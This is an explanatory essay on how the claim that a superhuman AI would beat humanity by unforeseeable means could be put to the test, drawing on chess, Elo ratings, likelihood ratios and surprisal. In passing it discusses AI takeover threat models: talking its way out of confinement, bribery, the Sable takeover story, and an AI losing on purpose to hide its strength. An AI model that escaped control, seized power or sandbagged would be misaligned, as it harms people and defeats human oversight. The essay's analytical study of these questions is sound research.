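# How to test the claim that a superhuman strategist would win by unforeseeable means

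## The claim that a smarter agent wins by moves no one foresees

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that an agent much smarter than humanity would defeat it in a conflict, and would do so by means that nobody could have named beforehand. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s and who, with Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The claim matters because of a common objection. People who doubt that an AI could overpower humanity tend to ask how, exactly, it would go about it. If Yudkowsky is right, the losing side could never answer that question in advance, and its failure to answer should reassure nobody. (Critics reply that a claim built this way is untestable.)

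Nobody has yet fought such an agent, so the argument relies on tasks in which people already face a stronger opponent, usually chess. Chess programs, or engines, are now far stronger than every human player, even on ordinary hardware, according to *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides from the University at Buffalo.

### The argument from chess

In *Belief in Intelligence*, written in 2008 and available on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what he believes when he believes that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Kasparov had recently retired as the strongest player in the world. Yudkowsky imagines the two playing each other, but he plays too weakly to tell them apart by their moves. To predict what either man will do, he can only pick the move that looks best to him, so he would make the same guess for both.

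He answers that the belief is about how the game ends. He puts more probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov than on draws or wins for Mr. G, so a win for Mr. G would prove him wrong. The more probability he puts on a Kasparov win, the larger the skill gap he believes in. A skill gap is how much better one side is than the other at the task in question, measured where possible by their results against each other.

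The same essay gives a more everyday example. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You have no idea which way the friend will turn at each junction, but you are confident enough of arriving that you get into the car. You would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took an entirely different route. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be next year by running a model forward step by step from where they are now. You can predict your arrival without knowing the steps or even the starting point, but you need to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to get there and knows the roads. The prediction fails if you are wrong about any of these.

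Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, dated 24 October 2008, describes a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, applies the argument to AI. A person who plays Stockfish 17, a leading chess engine, cannot predict its moves but can easily predict the winner. On this account, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its next step and the easier it is to predict where it will end up.

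A footnote on the same page discusses how anyone can know more about the result of a chess game than about the moves that produce it, when the rules are public and the moves fix the result exactly. Claude Shannon gave the main part of an answer in 1950. His *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* points out that every position is won for White, won for Black or drawn, but that no practical method tells us which. *Practice makes perfect*, in Plus, explains that if both sides played perfectly, the players would know how the game ends 10, 30 or 100 moves ahead. Real players don't know this because the rules have consequences that nobody has worked out, though a stronger player knows more of them than a weaker one. So when a player you already know to be stronger makes a move that surprises you, you have learned something about those consequences, and you should probably lower your estimate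 of your own chances.

"Stronger" needs a scale, and chess has a good one. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, from which one can calculate the expected score between two players, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If D is the first player's rating minus the second's, the first player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

When a player rated 2000 faces one rated 1800, D is 200 and the formula gives an expected score of just under 0.76, or about 76 points from 100 games. The Elo system is named after Árpád Élő, a Hungarian physics professor and chess master. According to ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, players gain points when they do better than the ratings predicted and lose points when they do worse, so a rating depends on results, not style of play.

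The scale also shows how bold some forecasts are. One essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, offers to bet the writer's life savings that AlphaZero, the self-taught program DeepMind announced in 2017, would win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters before they won one. The grandmasters would confer and send in one move a day. Ignoring draws, odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a gap of 800 Elo points. The writer admits that nobody has run the match, but the bet is still a definite prediction, and it doesn't mention any specific moves.

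Stockfish beats people over whole games, but that doesn't mean its judgement is better than a person's in every position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing. A person sees a draw, while Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search gets close enough to the point where a rule ends such games.

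### Vinge's Principle and Vingean uncertainty

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Yudkowsky, who wrote much of the AI material on that explanatory website, gives the reason there using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match. If you could name the move Deep Blue would make in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as Deep Blue. You can't play that well, so you can't name its move in every position.

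Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He noted that the result rules out only precise and consistent predictions, so predictions that are better than chance remain possible.

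Many of a strong player's moves are obvious. If you take its queen and it can take yours back, it will. A club player who correctly predicted nine in ten of the engine's moves could still lose every game because of the tenth. So the principle implies that a superior agent will sometimes do something its opponents did not predict, but it doesn't establish how often this will happen or whether the surprises will come at the points that decide the game.

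The principle also concerns identifying the exact move, which is harder than listing candidates that include it. Someone who could list five moves in every position, always including the engine's choice, would not play like the engine, because they would not know which of the five to choose. Such a list might be enough for a defender, though, if it were short enough to prepare for. The copying argument does not show that such lists are impossible.

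The Arbital text also qualifies its claim with the words "without machine aid". A reader objected in a comment that one could, in principle, predict every move Deep Blue makes by doing all its calculations with pencil and paper. The objection is correct, though nobody could do this during a game. It suggests that at least part of what we call the machine's superiority is speed. The claim that "nobody could have foreseen this" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much time and what tools the forecasters had. Anyone with a copy of the engine can predict its moves fairly well by running it.

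Yudkowsky calls the resulting state of mind Vingean uncertainty, which means being less sure of a smarter agent's next action but more sure of the final outcome. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails when people try to imagine minds greater than their own.

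Yudkowsky's version allows more prediction than Vinge's. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* holds that we can know some things about beings smarter than ourselves, even without knowing their goals. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could reasonably guess that the cables carried power efficiently, whatever the power was for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, went further and predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a roughly spherical wave at a good fraction of the speed of light. Vingean uncertainty permits this kind of forecast, which describes an outcome but almost none of the steps leading to it.

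Yampolskiy also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise should be roughly proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He gave no data for this conjecture, but it is useful because we can test whether surprise grows with the skill gap.

### Failing to imagine a strategy, and failing to recognise one

A chess player who doesn't know which move an opponent will choose can still list the legal ones, of which there are 20 at the start of the game. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) described a more serious form of ignorance, in which people cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in their minds and so cannot say precisely what it can and can't do. He called such an agent cognitively uncontainable. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on where it is acting. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice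 on the board, because the novice cannot imagine all the plans it might follow, but it is easily containable in the room at large, where the novice knows that it won't tip over the table.

Strong uncontainability means that people would not recognise a winning strategy as winning even if they were shown it beforehand. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. Running river water over nearby surfaces would make sense to that person, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not unless someone explained it or switched one on. People then did not know the facts that make it work, such as that compressing a gas heats it and letting it expand cools it. A planner that knew facts its opponents did not could similarly show them its whole plan without their seeing a threat in it.

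Arbital's discussion of strong uncontainability, parts of which Yampolskiy reproduces, gives arguments for and against the claim. In its favour, some fields, above all human psychology, are poorly understood, and new ways to exploit them have tended to come as a surprise. People in the 10th century also could not have set limits on what people in the 20th would do, although the two groups were biologically the same. Against the claim, some fields are well understood. Chemists know enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The absence of alien visitors is weaker evidence against the claim, because it would be harder to explain if there were an easy way to travel faster than light.

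The historical argument is weaker than it first looks because people in the later century had the same brains as their ancestors, plus a thousand years of accumulated experiment, industry and record-keeping. The comparison shows that a large advantage in *knowledge* can make a strategy unrecognisable. Whether a large advantage in intelligence would do the same depends on how quickly an intelligent agent could acquire facts that nobody else has, which the air conditioner example doesn't show.

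### Rich domains, and tic-tac-toe

Whether a smarter agent would win by unforeseeable moves depends on the domain of the contest. *Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines a domain as rich, relative to our intelligence, to the extent that its space of options is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and to the extent that our knowledge of how it works doesn't let us put firm limits on what someone could achieve in it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* also requires that further thinking yield improvements on the best solution so far. Guessing a long random password doesn't meet this requirement. The number of possible passwords is enormous, but a genius does no better than anyone else because a wrong guess doesn't help you choose the next one.

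Both parts of the claim fail in tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses), as its proponents acknowledge. A person who knows the basic strategy plays perfectly, so a superintelligence that played only on the grid could do no better than draw against them, and none of its moves would surprise them.

The entry on rich domains ranks tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, each taken as pure logic, at the narrow end of a scale that runs up through the human brain and the Internet to the real world. Chess meets the first half of the definition, since nobody can search it all, but not the second, since its rules are complete and known to everyone. We can be sure, for example, that no engine will ever win with a bare king. This is slightly awkward for the chess argument, because the most familiar evidence for the claim comes from a game with firm limits, while the claim is mostly about places where we may not know the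 limits. Chess results cannot settle whether people will do better in those places, where they can call on physics, law and numbers, or worse, because they lack a complete rulebook.

Yudkowsky's side replies that even tic-tac-toe is never played as pure logic. In the real world, a sufficiently able program might turn its own transistors into a radio, get onto the Internet and pay a bystander to punch the opponent. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists similar tactics for chess, such as bribing the referee, drugging the opponent and moving pieces while nobody is looking. This is a fair warning to anyone who calls a system safely boxed in. But the thesis is hedged. It is that real-world problems are rich, or could be "so far as we know", which makes it partly a statement about human ignorance. Anyone testing the larger claim must therefore decide beforehand which moves count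 as part of the game.

### "Unforeseen" and "will win" are separate statements

The claim combines two statements, that the agent will win and that no one will foresee the means it uses. Neither implies the other, but people often treat them as one because engines win with moves no one foresaw.

Unpredictable play often loses. A beginner who moves at random is very hard to predict but loses, and the same would be true of a machine that drew its moves at random from your own forecasts of Deep Blue's moves. Yudkowsky concedes that an AI might baffle people by searching a part of a rich domain that they find difficult, while being less competent than they are overall. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. An agent can also win without surprising anyone. With a king and queen against a lone king, the stronger side wins by a method that every beginner's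 manual explains, even if the defender knows the whole procedure.

The two statements also need different evidence. We can be confident that Kasparov will win because of his past results, which his rating summarizes. No such record exists for an AI against humanity. Arbital lists victories that a sufficiently powerful AI might achieve, such as talking its way out of confinement or taking over the stock market within a month, starting with $1,000, but it supports them with an analogy to a superhuman Go player who wins even after giving its opponent a handicap. Also, if "smarter" just means better at getting its way, the smarter agent wins by definition and there is nothing to test. A real test would first establish the skill gap by some other measure, or from earlier contests, and then look at who wins.

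Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to measure how much a result should change opinion about a claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A result with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's opinion. Suppose the claim is that Anna is 200 Elo points stronger than Ben, the alternative is that they are equal, and draws don't occur. Anna's probability of winning a game is 0.76 under the claim and 0.5 under the alternative, so if she wins, the ratio is 1.52 and an observer should multiply the odds on the claim by that figure. One win is weak evidence, but ten wins in a row, if the games are independent, multiply the odds by about 66.

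Suppose Anna plays a move that no expert had considered. Players much stronger than the experts often do this, but so do much weaker players. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations may be close to 1, in which case the surprise is almost no evidence about who will win. The move is a bad sign for Ben only if something else, such as Anna's earlier results, has already shown that she is much stronger than the experts.

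## Turning the claim into predictions that can fail

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the fullest version of the complaint that nobody can test claims like this one. The three writers are hardly neutral, since they run Mechanize, an AI company, and write that its critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

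They ask for a theory with some evidence behind it, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a real hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs and none that anyone can check on earlier systems. Evidence could still refute such a theory in principle, but it would come too late to be useful.

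### Motives and strategy

The essay mainly disputes a claim about what AIs would want. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that current training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and they cite cases such as the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person. This disagreement has no bearing on whether an AI with bad intentions would succeed, because an AI with thoroughly human motives, or one taking orders from a human general, could still win by means that nobody foresaw. A review of the book in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, treats as separate open questions how hard it is to align an AI (to make it pursue the goals its makers intend) and whether a misaligned one would overthrow humanity.

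The charge has less force against the claim about strategy. A chatbot that behaves kindly may be kind or pretending, so its behaviour fits either theory of its motives. A system cannot fake a win against a prepared opponent, though it could lose on purpose to hide its strength. The argument from chess also concerns existing machines, so people who use it are committed to a claim about systems weaker than a superintelligence.

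The charge does apply to the claim in its final form. Only a real conflict would show whether an AI much smarter than humanity beats it. The usual way to check a military forecast is to examine the plan, but believers also say that nobody can name the plan in advance.

### Is the sceptic's view any easier to test?

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now warns of the dangers of advanced AI. Barnett had complained earlier that its researchers rarely offer novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe. He thought that anyone whose model supports such sweeping and confident claims should be able to use it to predict something new beforehand. Yudkowsky answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out, because forecasting usually works the other way round.

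An endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. We can be this confident only because physicists have watched many atoms of the same kind, half of which decay in the first minute. Similarly, a climatologist who can't predict the weather two months from now may still forecast the climate of 2100, but the same model also gives forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and we would distrust it if it didn't. So Yudkowsky can be right about endpoints and still should give his critics some predictions about the years before, though not every prediction they ask for. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth should be able to say where telescopes will find it next month, but needn't know its colour.

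A defender of MIRI replied to Barnett that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. On this view, calling a theory unfalsifiable means that it and its rival predict the same observations, so the rival is equally unfalsifiable. If both camps expect AI to become steadily more capable and disagree only about the final outcome, nothing that happens before then favours either camp. This is unfortunate, but it doesn't count against MIRI in particular.

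Under the ordinary definition, though, a claim can be unfalsifiable even when its denial is falsifiable. No finite period of peace would refute "an AI will one day defeat humanity", while a single defeat would refute "no AI ever will". Likelihood ratios reduce this asymmetry by letting each year without a defeat count as some evidence against the prediction. Someone who puts the chance of defeat at 2% a year gives a quiet year a probability of 98%, while a sceptic gives it nearly 100%. Each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds on the prediction by about 0.98, and 30 of them cut the odds to a little over half their starting value. This test is very slow, and it works only if the believer will name a yearly figure.

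The reply is right that an observation helps only where the two camps expect different things. But their expectations about strategy seem to differ well before the end, in many ways that we could measure now.

### Extracting a prediction from an argument

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes how to get testable predictions from arguments that don't seem to contain any. Under its definition, a statement is a prediction if someone who believes it should expect to see different things from someone who doesn't. One example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that AI is impossible because a machine could never recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence (roughly, a statement about itself that is true but that it cannot prove). The argument puts no limit on what a machine could do, so it is unclear how anyone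 would test it. But the intuition behind it seems to be that such sentences cause real trouble for machines, which gives the weaker but testable prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs.

The person who made the argument may disown the extracted prediction. Armstrong and colleagues don't regard this as fatal, but they warn against using the method to exaggerate an opponent's view or scale back one's own. They also warn that the extracted version usually rules out less than the original appeared to. Bruce Edmonds, for instance, showed that no intelligence outperforms all others in every possible circumstance. This still allows a program to beat every human in every situation that a human will ever meet, so it doesn't prove that AI cannot surpass us, even though it sounds as if it does.

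An AI might fail to defeat humanity even if every prediction below came true. If they all failed, the argument from chess would lose its support, although someone might still reach the same conclusion by a different argument.

### Five predictions

Here, a "believer" thinks that a much smarter agent would reliably win by means its opponents could not foresee, and a "sceptic" doubts it. Real sceptics hold a range of views, and many would accept some of the entries in the left-hand column for chess.

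| Prediction | A believer expects | A sceptic expects |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Experts fail to list most of the strategies that a more skilled system uses, and they list fewer as the skill gap grows | With time and tools, experts list most of them, and a larger gap makes little difference |
| Quality | The less the experts expected a move, the more the system's later results exceed their forecasts | Unexpected moves are mostly errors or oddities, and the results after them are no better than forecast |
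| Handicap | Each increase in the skill gap overcomes a larger shortage of resources | Extra skill soon stops making up for missing resources |
| Preparation | The system keeps most of its edge over defenders who have had time, tools and practice | The edge mostly disappears once defenders have studied the system |
| Transfer | The pattern appears in business, security, politics and research as well as in games | The pattern appears only in games and similar tasks, with fixed rules and quick feedback |

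The copying argument about Deep Blue doesn't rule out that experts could list a stronger player's likely moves, but a believer has to deny that they could. The natural measure is the coverage rate, the share of an agent's strategies that experts had listed before seeing them. If the rate fell from 80% for a system slightly better than the experts to 50% for a much better one and 20% for one better still, a believer could count that as support for the claim. A steady 80% would support the sceptic. A steady 20% would support neither, since the experts may just be bad at writing lists.

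**Quality.** Arbital describes a machine called RandomBlue, which draws its moves at random from your own forecasts of Deep Blue's moves. Both programs surprise you equally, but a surprising move by Deep Blue should lower your hopes of winning, while the same move by RandomBlue should make you expect to win sooner. This suggests a sharper prediction than the one in the table. Surprising moves should on average lead to worse results than forecast for systems weaker than the forecasters, and better results for stronger systems. The relation should reverse at about the point where the system becomes stronger than the forecasters. If surprising moves were followed by disappointing results even for the most skilled systems, that would be a serious problem for the claim.

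**Handicap.** Chess players start with equal armies, but a new AI would presumably start with far less than humanity has. Believers and sceptics can agree that a better player can overcome a bigger disadvantage, at least up to a point. Testers could take pairs of opponents with different skill gaps and find the disadvantage that makes each pair's contest even. A believer expects this disadvantage to keep growing with the skill gap. A sceptic expects it to level off well short of the disadvantage an AI would face in the real world. In tic-tac-toe, it levels off almost immediately. Both sides expect some growth at first, so growth alone would settle little, and the believer has to say beforehand how far it should go.

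A trick that wins the first game may stop working once defenders have seen it, and even a very strong system can have blind spots for them to find. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the example of a blocked position that the engine evaluates as a win but a person can see is drawn. Someone who knew of this weakness could try to steer games towards such positions. A sceptic of the claim therefore expects defenders to close much of the gap with practice, while a believer expects the system to find something new each time.

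A believer can fairly object that people might get no practice against the AI that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers must test all their ideas on AIs too weak to win, and that these ideas must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that companies have made their AI models more controllable by releasing them and fixing the problems that appear. Testers could examine this disagreement by letting defenders train for as long as they like against a weaker system, then having them face a stronger one they have never met. The result would favour the sceptic if the training helped a lot against the stronger system, and the believer if it hardly helped. The second result would be more worrying than any defeat of unprepared people.

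**Transfer.** Yudkowsky suggests that an agent is harder to model fully in one's mind in richer domains, so on his view its moves should surprise us more in the real world than in chess. A sceptic expects the agent's advantage to be smaller in the real world, because luck matters more, experiments take time and nobody can practise against a copy of the world millions of times. Among sceptics, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that AI will have a great advantage in long-term planning, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

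Barnett has also asked what the chess analogy assumes. Chess has two players, and one wins only if the other loses. Why should all of humanity count as one player and all AIs as the other? Does "winning" mean killing everyone, or just ending up with more resources? The rules of a test in an open domain have to specify who the players are and what counts as winning. Otherwise, each side can reinterpret the result afterwards.

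Each prediction can fail on its own, and the conclusion depends on which ones do. If the predictions about means and quality fail while the other three hold, a smarter AI would still win, but by methods that experts could name, so asking "how, exactly?" would be a sensible way to prepare. If the predictions about handicap and preparation fail instead, people would keep beating AIs despite being surprised by them.

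### "The systems tested were not smart enough"

A believer can answer any disappointing result by saying that the system tested was not smart enough. Sometimes this is correct, because the claim is about an agent much smarter than humanity, and nobody has one to test. S.K., a pseudonymous reader who answered the Mechanize essay point by point on the discussion site LessWrong, argues in a similar way that no known AI model could survive without people or take over from them. A model that tried to destroy humanity would therefore gain nothing, so we learn little from the fact that none has tried. This seems right as an argument about takeover attempts.

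The reply that a losing system was too weak becomes an excuse when the believer gives it only after seeing the result and sets no limit on its use. Testers can guard against this by agreeing beforehand on how large a skill gap counts and measuring that gap by something other than the final exercise. If they measure skill only by who wins the exercise, every system that loses will count as too weak, and the claim can't fail.

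The rule also has to apply to both successes and failures. If a system's failure wouldn't count against the claim, its success can't count in favour. Anyone who offers Stockfish as evidence has accepted that results from machines far short of a general superintelligence are relevant, so they can't dismiss a similar machine because it did badly.

Testers can also widen the skill gap by using weaker human forecasters, who are easy to find. Novices, club players and grandmasters could all forecast the moves of the same engine or the same human master. If surprise depends on the gap, stronger forecasters should be less surprised, even though the player stays the same. This gives testers gaps of 800 Elo points or more without building a new AI.

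This method is limited because a novice and a master live in the same century and can read the same books. Yudkowsky's example of strong uncontainability, the medieval householder who can't recognise an air conditioner, depends on one side knowing facts that nobody on the other side knows, and contests between people will rarely reproduce this. If the forecasters did well, that would count against the claim that people fail to *think of* a smarter agent's strategies, but much less against the claim that they would fail to recognise them.

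Sceptics can also explain away an unfavourable result. They can say that it was only a game, that the defenders were not real experts, or that the defenders would have found the answer with another month. Any of these may be true in a particular case, but a sceptic who wants to rely on one should say so before the test.

### Slopes and thresholds

The best protection against the escape clause is to test a trend. Believers already claim that as skill rises, the moves become harder to predict and the result becomes easier to predict. They make this claim about AI in general on the If Anyone Builds It website and about chess programs on Arbital. If they are right, the trend should appear among existing systems. None of these systems needs to be superintelligent, because the prediction is about the differences between them.

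Suppose testers take five systems of clearly different skill and measure how well the same experts cover each one's strategies. A believer expects the more skilled system to have the lower coverage rate in most of the ten possible pairs. Suppose a sceptic thinks coverage has nothing to do with skill, so that all 120 possible orderings of the five rates are equally likely (ignoring ties). The sceptic would then give a 1 in 120 chance that the more skilled system has the lower rate in all ten pairs. If the believer, allowing for noise, gave this result a probability of one half, it would favour the believer's view with a likelihood ratio of 60.

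The test can also count against the believer. The same sceptic would give a 71 in 120 chance, or about 59%, that no more than five of the ten pairs match the believer's prediction. A believer who takes the trend seriously might give that result a 5% chance. If it happened, the odds on the claim would fall by a factor of about 12, and the believer could not dismiss the result by saying that the strongest of the five systems was not a superintelligence. The believer could still blame the measurements, so the testers would need to set them up carefully. Most importantly, the experts must be about equally familiar with all five systems. If they have studied the older, weaker ones for years, the newest will surprise them most even if skill has nothing to do with it.

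Suppose the believer instead predicts a single threshold of intelligence, below which an AI has no special advantage and above which it wins by means that nobody can foresee. If the believer won't say where the threshold might be, they can explain any test in which the AI shows no special advantage by placing the threshold higher. Both sides give that result the same probability, so its likelihood ratio is 1 however often testers repeat the test.

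A threshold claim can be tested, though slowly, if its holder is willing to assign probabilities to where the threshold lies. Suppose future gains in capability are divided into ten steps, and the believer thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of them. The believer then gives a probability of 0.7 to seeing no effect in the first three steps, while a sceptic who expects no effect at all gives it 1. For the first eight steps, the believer's probability is 0.2, so if no effect has appeared by then, the odds on the claim have fallen to a fifth of what they were. But if the threshold is real and lies at the ninth step, the test will have made people more confident that there is no danger just before the effect appears.

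Believers in the claim can reply, with some force, that a flat trend among today's systems may not hold for the next ones. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that smooth underlying changes can produce abrupt changes in results. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains and otherwise look much like them, but only humans have been to the moon. They also expect a feedback loop once AIs can build smarter AIs. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on the same website, they add that AI development could get out of control quietly, inside a laboratory, with no earlier incident to alert anyone.

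Their other main example is less helpful to them. In a lump of uranium, each neutron produces on average some number *k* of new neutrons. When *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, and when it is above 1 the reaction runs away. This is a true threshold, but it gives plenty of warning. Below the threshold, a single neutron starts a chain that contains, on average,

1 / (1 − *k*)

neutrons in all, counting itself. That is 2 neutrons when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A physicist who adds uranium bit by bit and keeps counting can see the threshold coming and estimate where it is. So even a claim about a threshold can imply a trend below it, provided that somebody knows what to count.

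Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where the threshold for intelligence is. We don't know which change made the difference in our ancestors, so we can't look at an AI and tell how close it is. They may be right, but then they also can't rule out a visible trend before the threshold. The five predictions are reasonable guesses about where to look for one.

They also concede that thresholds don't matter much to their argument, which requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us. They treat the possibility of a sudden jump as a reason to act early. A trend test is therefore relevant to their argument but not decisive, because skill could improve steadily while experts' ability to foresee AI strategies stayed level for a long time and then collapsed.

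Barnett and colleagues have even less reason to object to the test. They think AIs will pass through a long range of intermediate power, like that of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily take over the world either. They conclude that people will have time to notice and correct problems. If that range exists, researchers could also measure all five slopes on the systems within it.

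Nobody has to wait for the results of these tests before acting. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity will have to act before it is certain, and someone could agree with them and still want to know which way the trends are going.

### Results that both sides expect

Another engine victory at ordinary chess would provide almost no evidence for the claim, because believers and sceptics both expect it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* would bet life savings on AlphaZero against the world's grandmasters, but it also draws from chess the lesson that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". Many sceptics would agree with both points. If a believer gives the engine a 99.99% chance of winning and a sceptic gives it 99.9%, a win has a likelihood ratio of 1.0009, and it would take about 770 such wins to double the odds on the claim. A single game in which the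 engine starts without its queen could provide more evidence, if the two sides disagreed about who would win.

People's failure to explain how an AI would defeat humanity doesn't test the claim either. Believers expect this failure because they think the winning strategy is beyond people, while sceptics expect it because they think no such strategy exists. Each side tends to take the failure as confirmation, but it supports neither because both predicted it. Friendly or alarming behaviour by chatbots doesn't help, since it is evidence about AIs' goals and hardly any evidence about whether they could achieve them.

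One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a detailed story of a takeover by a fictional AI called Sable, and S.K. treats Sable's plan as one of many that a superintelligence might choose. If a panel of experts showed that the plan would fail, a believer could fairly reply that a real superintelligence would find a better one. If the panel found that the plan would work, this would be strong evidence that an AI could win, but people would also have written down a winning strategy in advance.

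## Measuring how surprising a strategy is to experts

Believers and sceptics disagree about whether experts can foresee what a more skilled player will do. To find out, testers need the experts' forecasts before play begins and a way to score them afterwards. The usual score is surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability *p* that the forecasters gave to what happened:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

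Surprisal is measured in bits. An event has a surprisal of 1 bit if the forecasters gave it a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if they gave it 1/4, and 10 bits if they gave it 1/1,024. Each extra bit means they thought the event half as likely. An event they were certain would happen has a surprisal of 0.

Some things are harder to forecast than others, and a fair score has to allow for this. In *Predicating Predictivity* (2019), a blog post, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan observes that a weather forecaster will be right more often in Las Vegas than in Boston. Testers can therefore compare the surprisal with the amount that the forecasters themselves expected. If they gave the possible events probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, their expected surprisal, also known as entropy, is

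−(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Excess surprisal is the actual surprisal minus the expected surprisal. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For calibrated forecasters, excess surprisal averages zero over many forecasts.

*Entropy in the Opening*, a post on the chess site Lichess, applies both measures to a game between Magnus Carlsen and Teimour Radjabov. The probability of each move is simply how often masters had played it before. In one position they had pushed the same pawn in 430 of 462 earlier games, so another pawn push would have had a surprisal of only 0.1 bits. Radjabov moved a bishop instead. At most 32 earlier games had gone that way, which makes the surprisal at least 3.8 bits, when the expected surprisal was well under 1 bit. (He lost, but his troubles began later in the game.)

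The example also shows two weaknesses of using past games to estimate a move's probability. A move that nobody has played gets a probability of zero, so its surprisal is infinite. The bishop move had also recently become more popular than the database suggested, so a grandmaster who kept up with opening fashions would have been less surprised.

### Models of human play

A statistical model of human play avoids the problem of zeros because it gives every legal move some probability, even in a new position. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes one that Regan developed to catch people who use computers to cheat at chess. Its inputs are a player's Elo rating and the values that strong engines give each legal move at several search depths. The rating sets three parameters, which represent strategic judgement, consistency in tactical positions and depth of thinking. Regan fitted them to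 face-to-face games from 2010 to 2019 between players of nearly equal rating, with ratings ranging from 1025 (roughly a bright beginner) to 2825 (a contender for the world championship).

Under his main formula, a move's surprisal in bits equals the best move's surprisal multiplied by a factor that grows with how much worse the engines rate the move. If players of a certain rating find the best move half the time, its surprisal is 1 bit. A weaker move with a factor of 4 then has a surprisal of 4 bits, or a probability of 1 in 16.

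This makes the model bad at detecting brilliant moves. It gives high probabilities to moves that engines rate highly, with only a small correction for moves that look bad until the engine searches deeply. A winning move that no human would consider might therefore get low surprisal.

Maia, a set of neural networks that predict the moves of people at particular ratings, is a better measure of surprise. It was trained on millions of online games without engine evaluations, so it can give a low probability to the best move on the board. But the original versions imitate club players, so a move they give a low probability may still be routine for a grandmaster.

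Testers should first try any model on ordinary human games. In 1986 the statistician David Spiegelhalter published a test for forecasters that adds up the differences between their actual and expected scores, then divides the total by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. A result far from zero normally means that the forecasts are bad. In *Predicating Predictivity*, Regan proposes using this test to judge players instead. Once a model fits human players of a given rating, a result far from zero suggests that the player isn't behaving like one of them. Testers could do the same with an AI. If excess surprisal averages about zero on human games but well above zero on the AI's games, they have reason to attribute the difference to the AI's play rather than to a fault in the model.

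A strategy can surprise experts for reasons other than superior skill. Regan found that the chess engines he uses agree with each other on only 75–80% of moves. Leading engines are usually close in strength (three were within 15 Elo points of one another in his 2024 figures), so much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in style or from positions with several good moves. To find out how much surprise a skill gap adds, testers need to measure how often equally skilled players surprise each other.

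### Move 37 and move 78

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world Go titles, by four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators, and Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's own account of the project, puts the move's chance of being played at 1 in 10,000.

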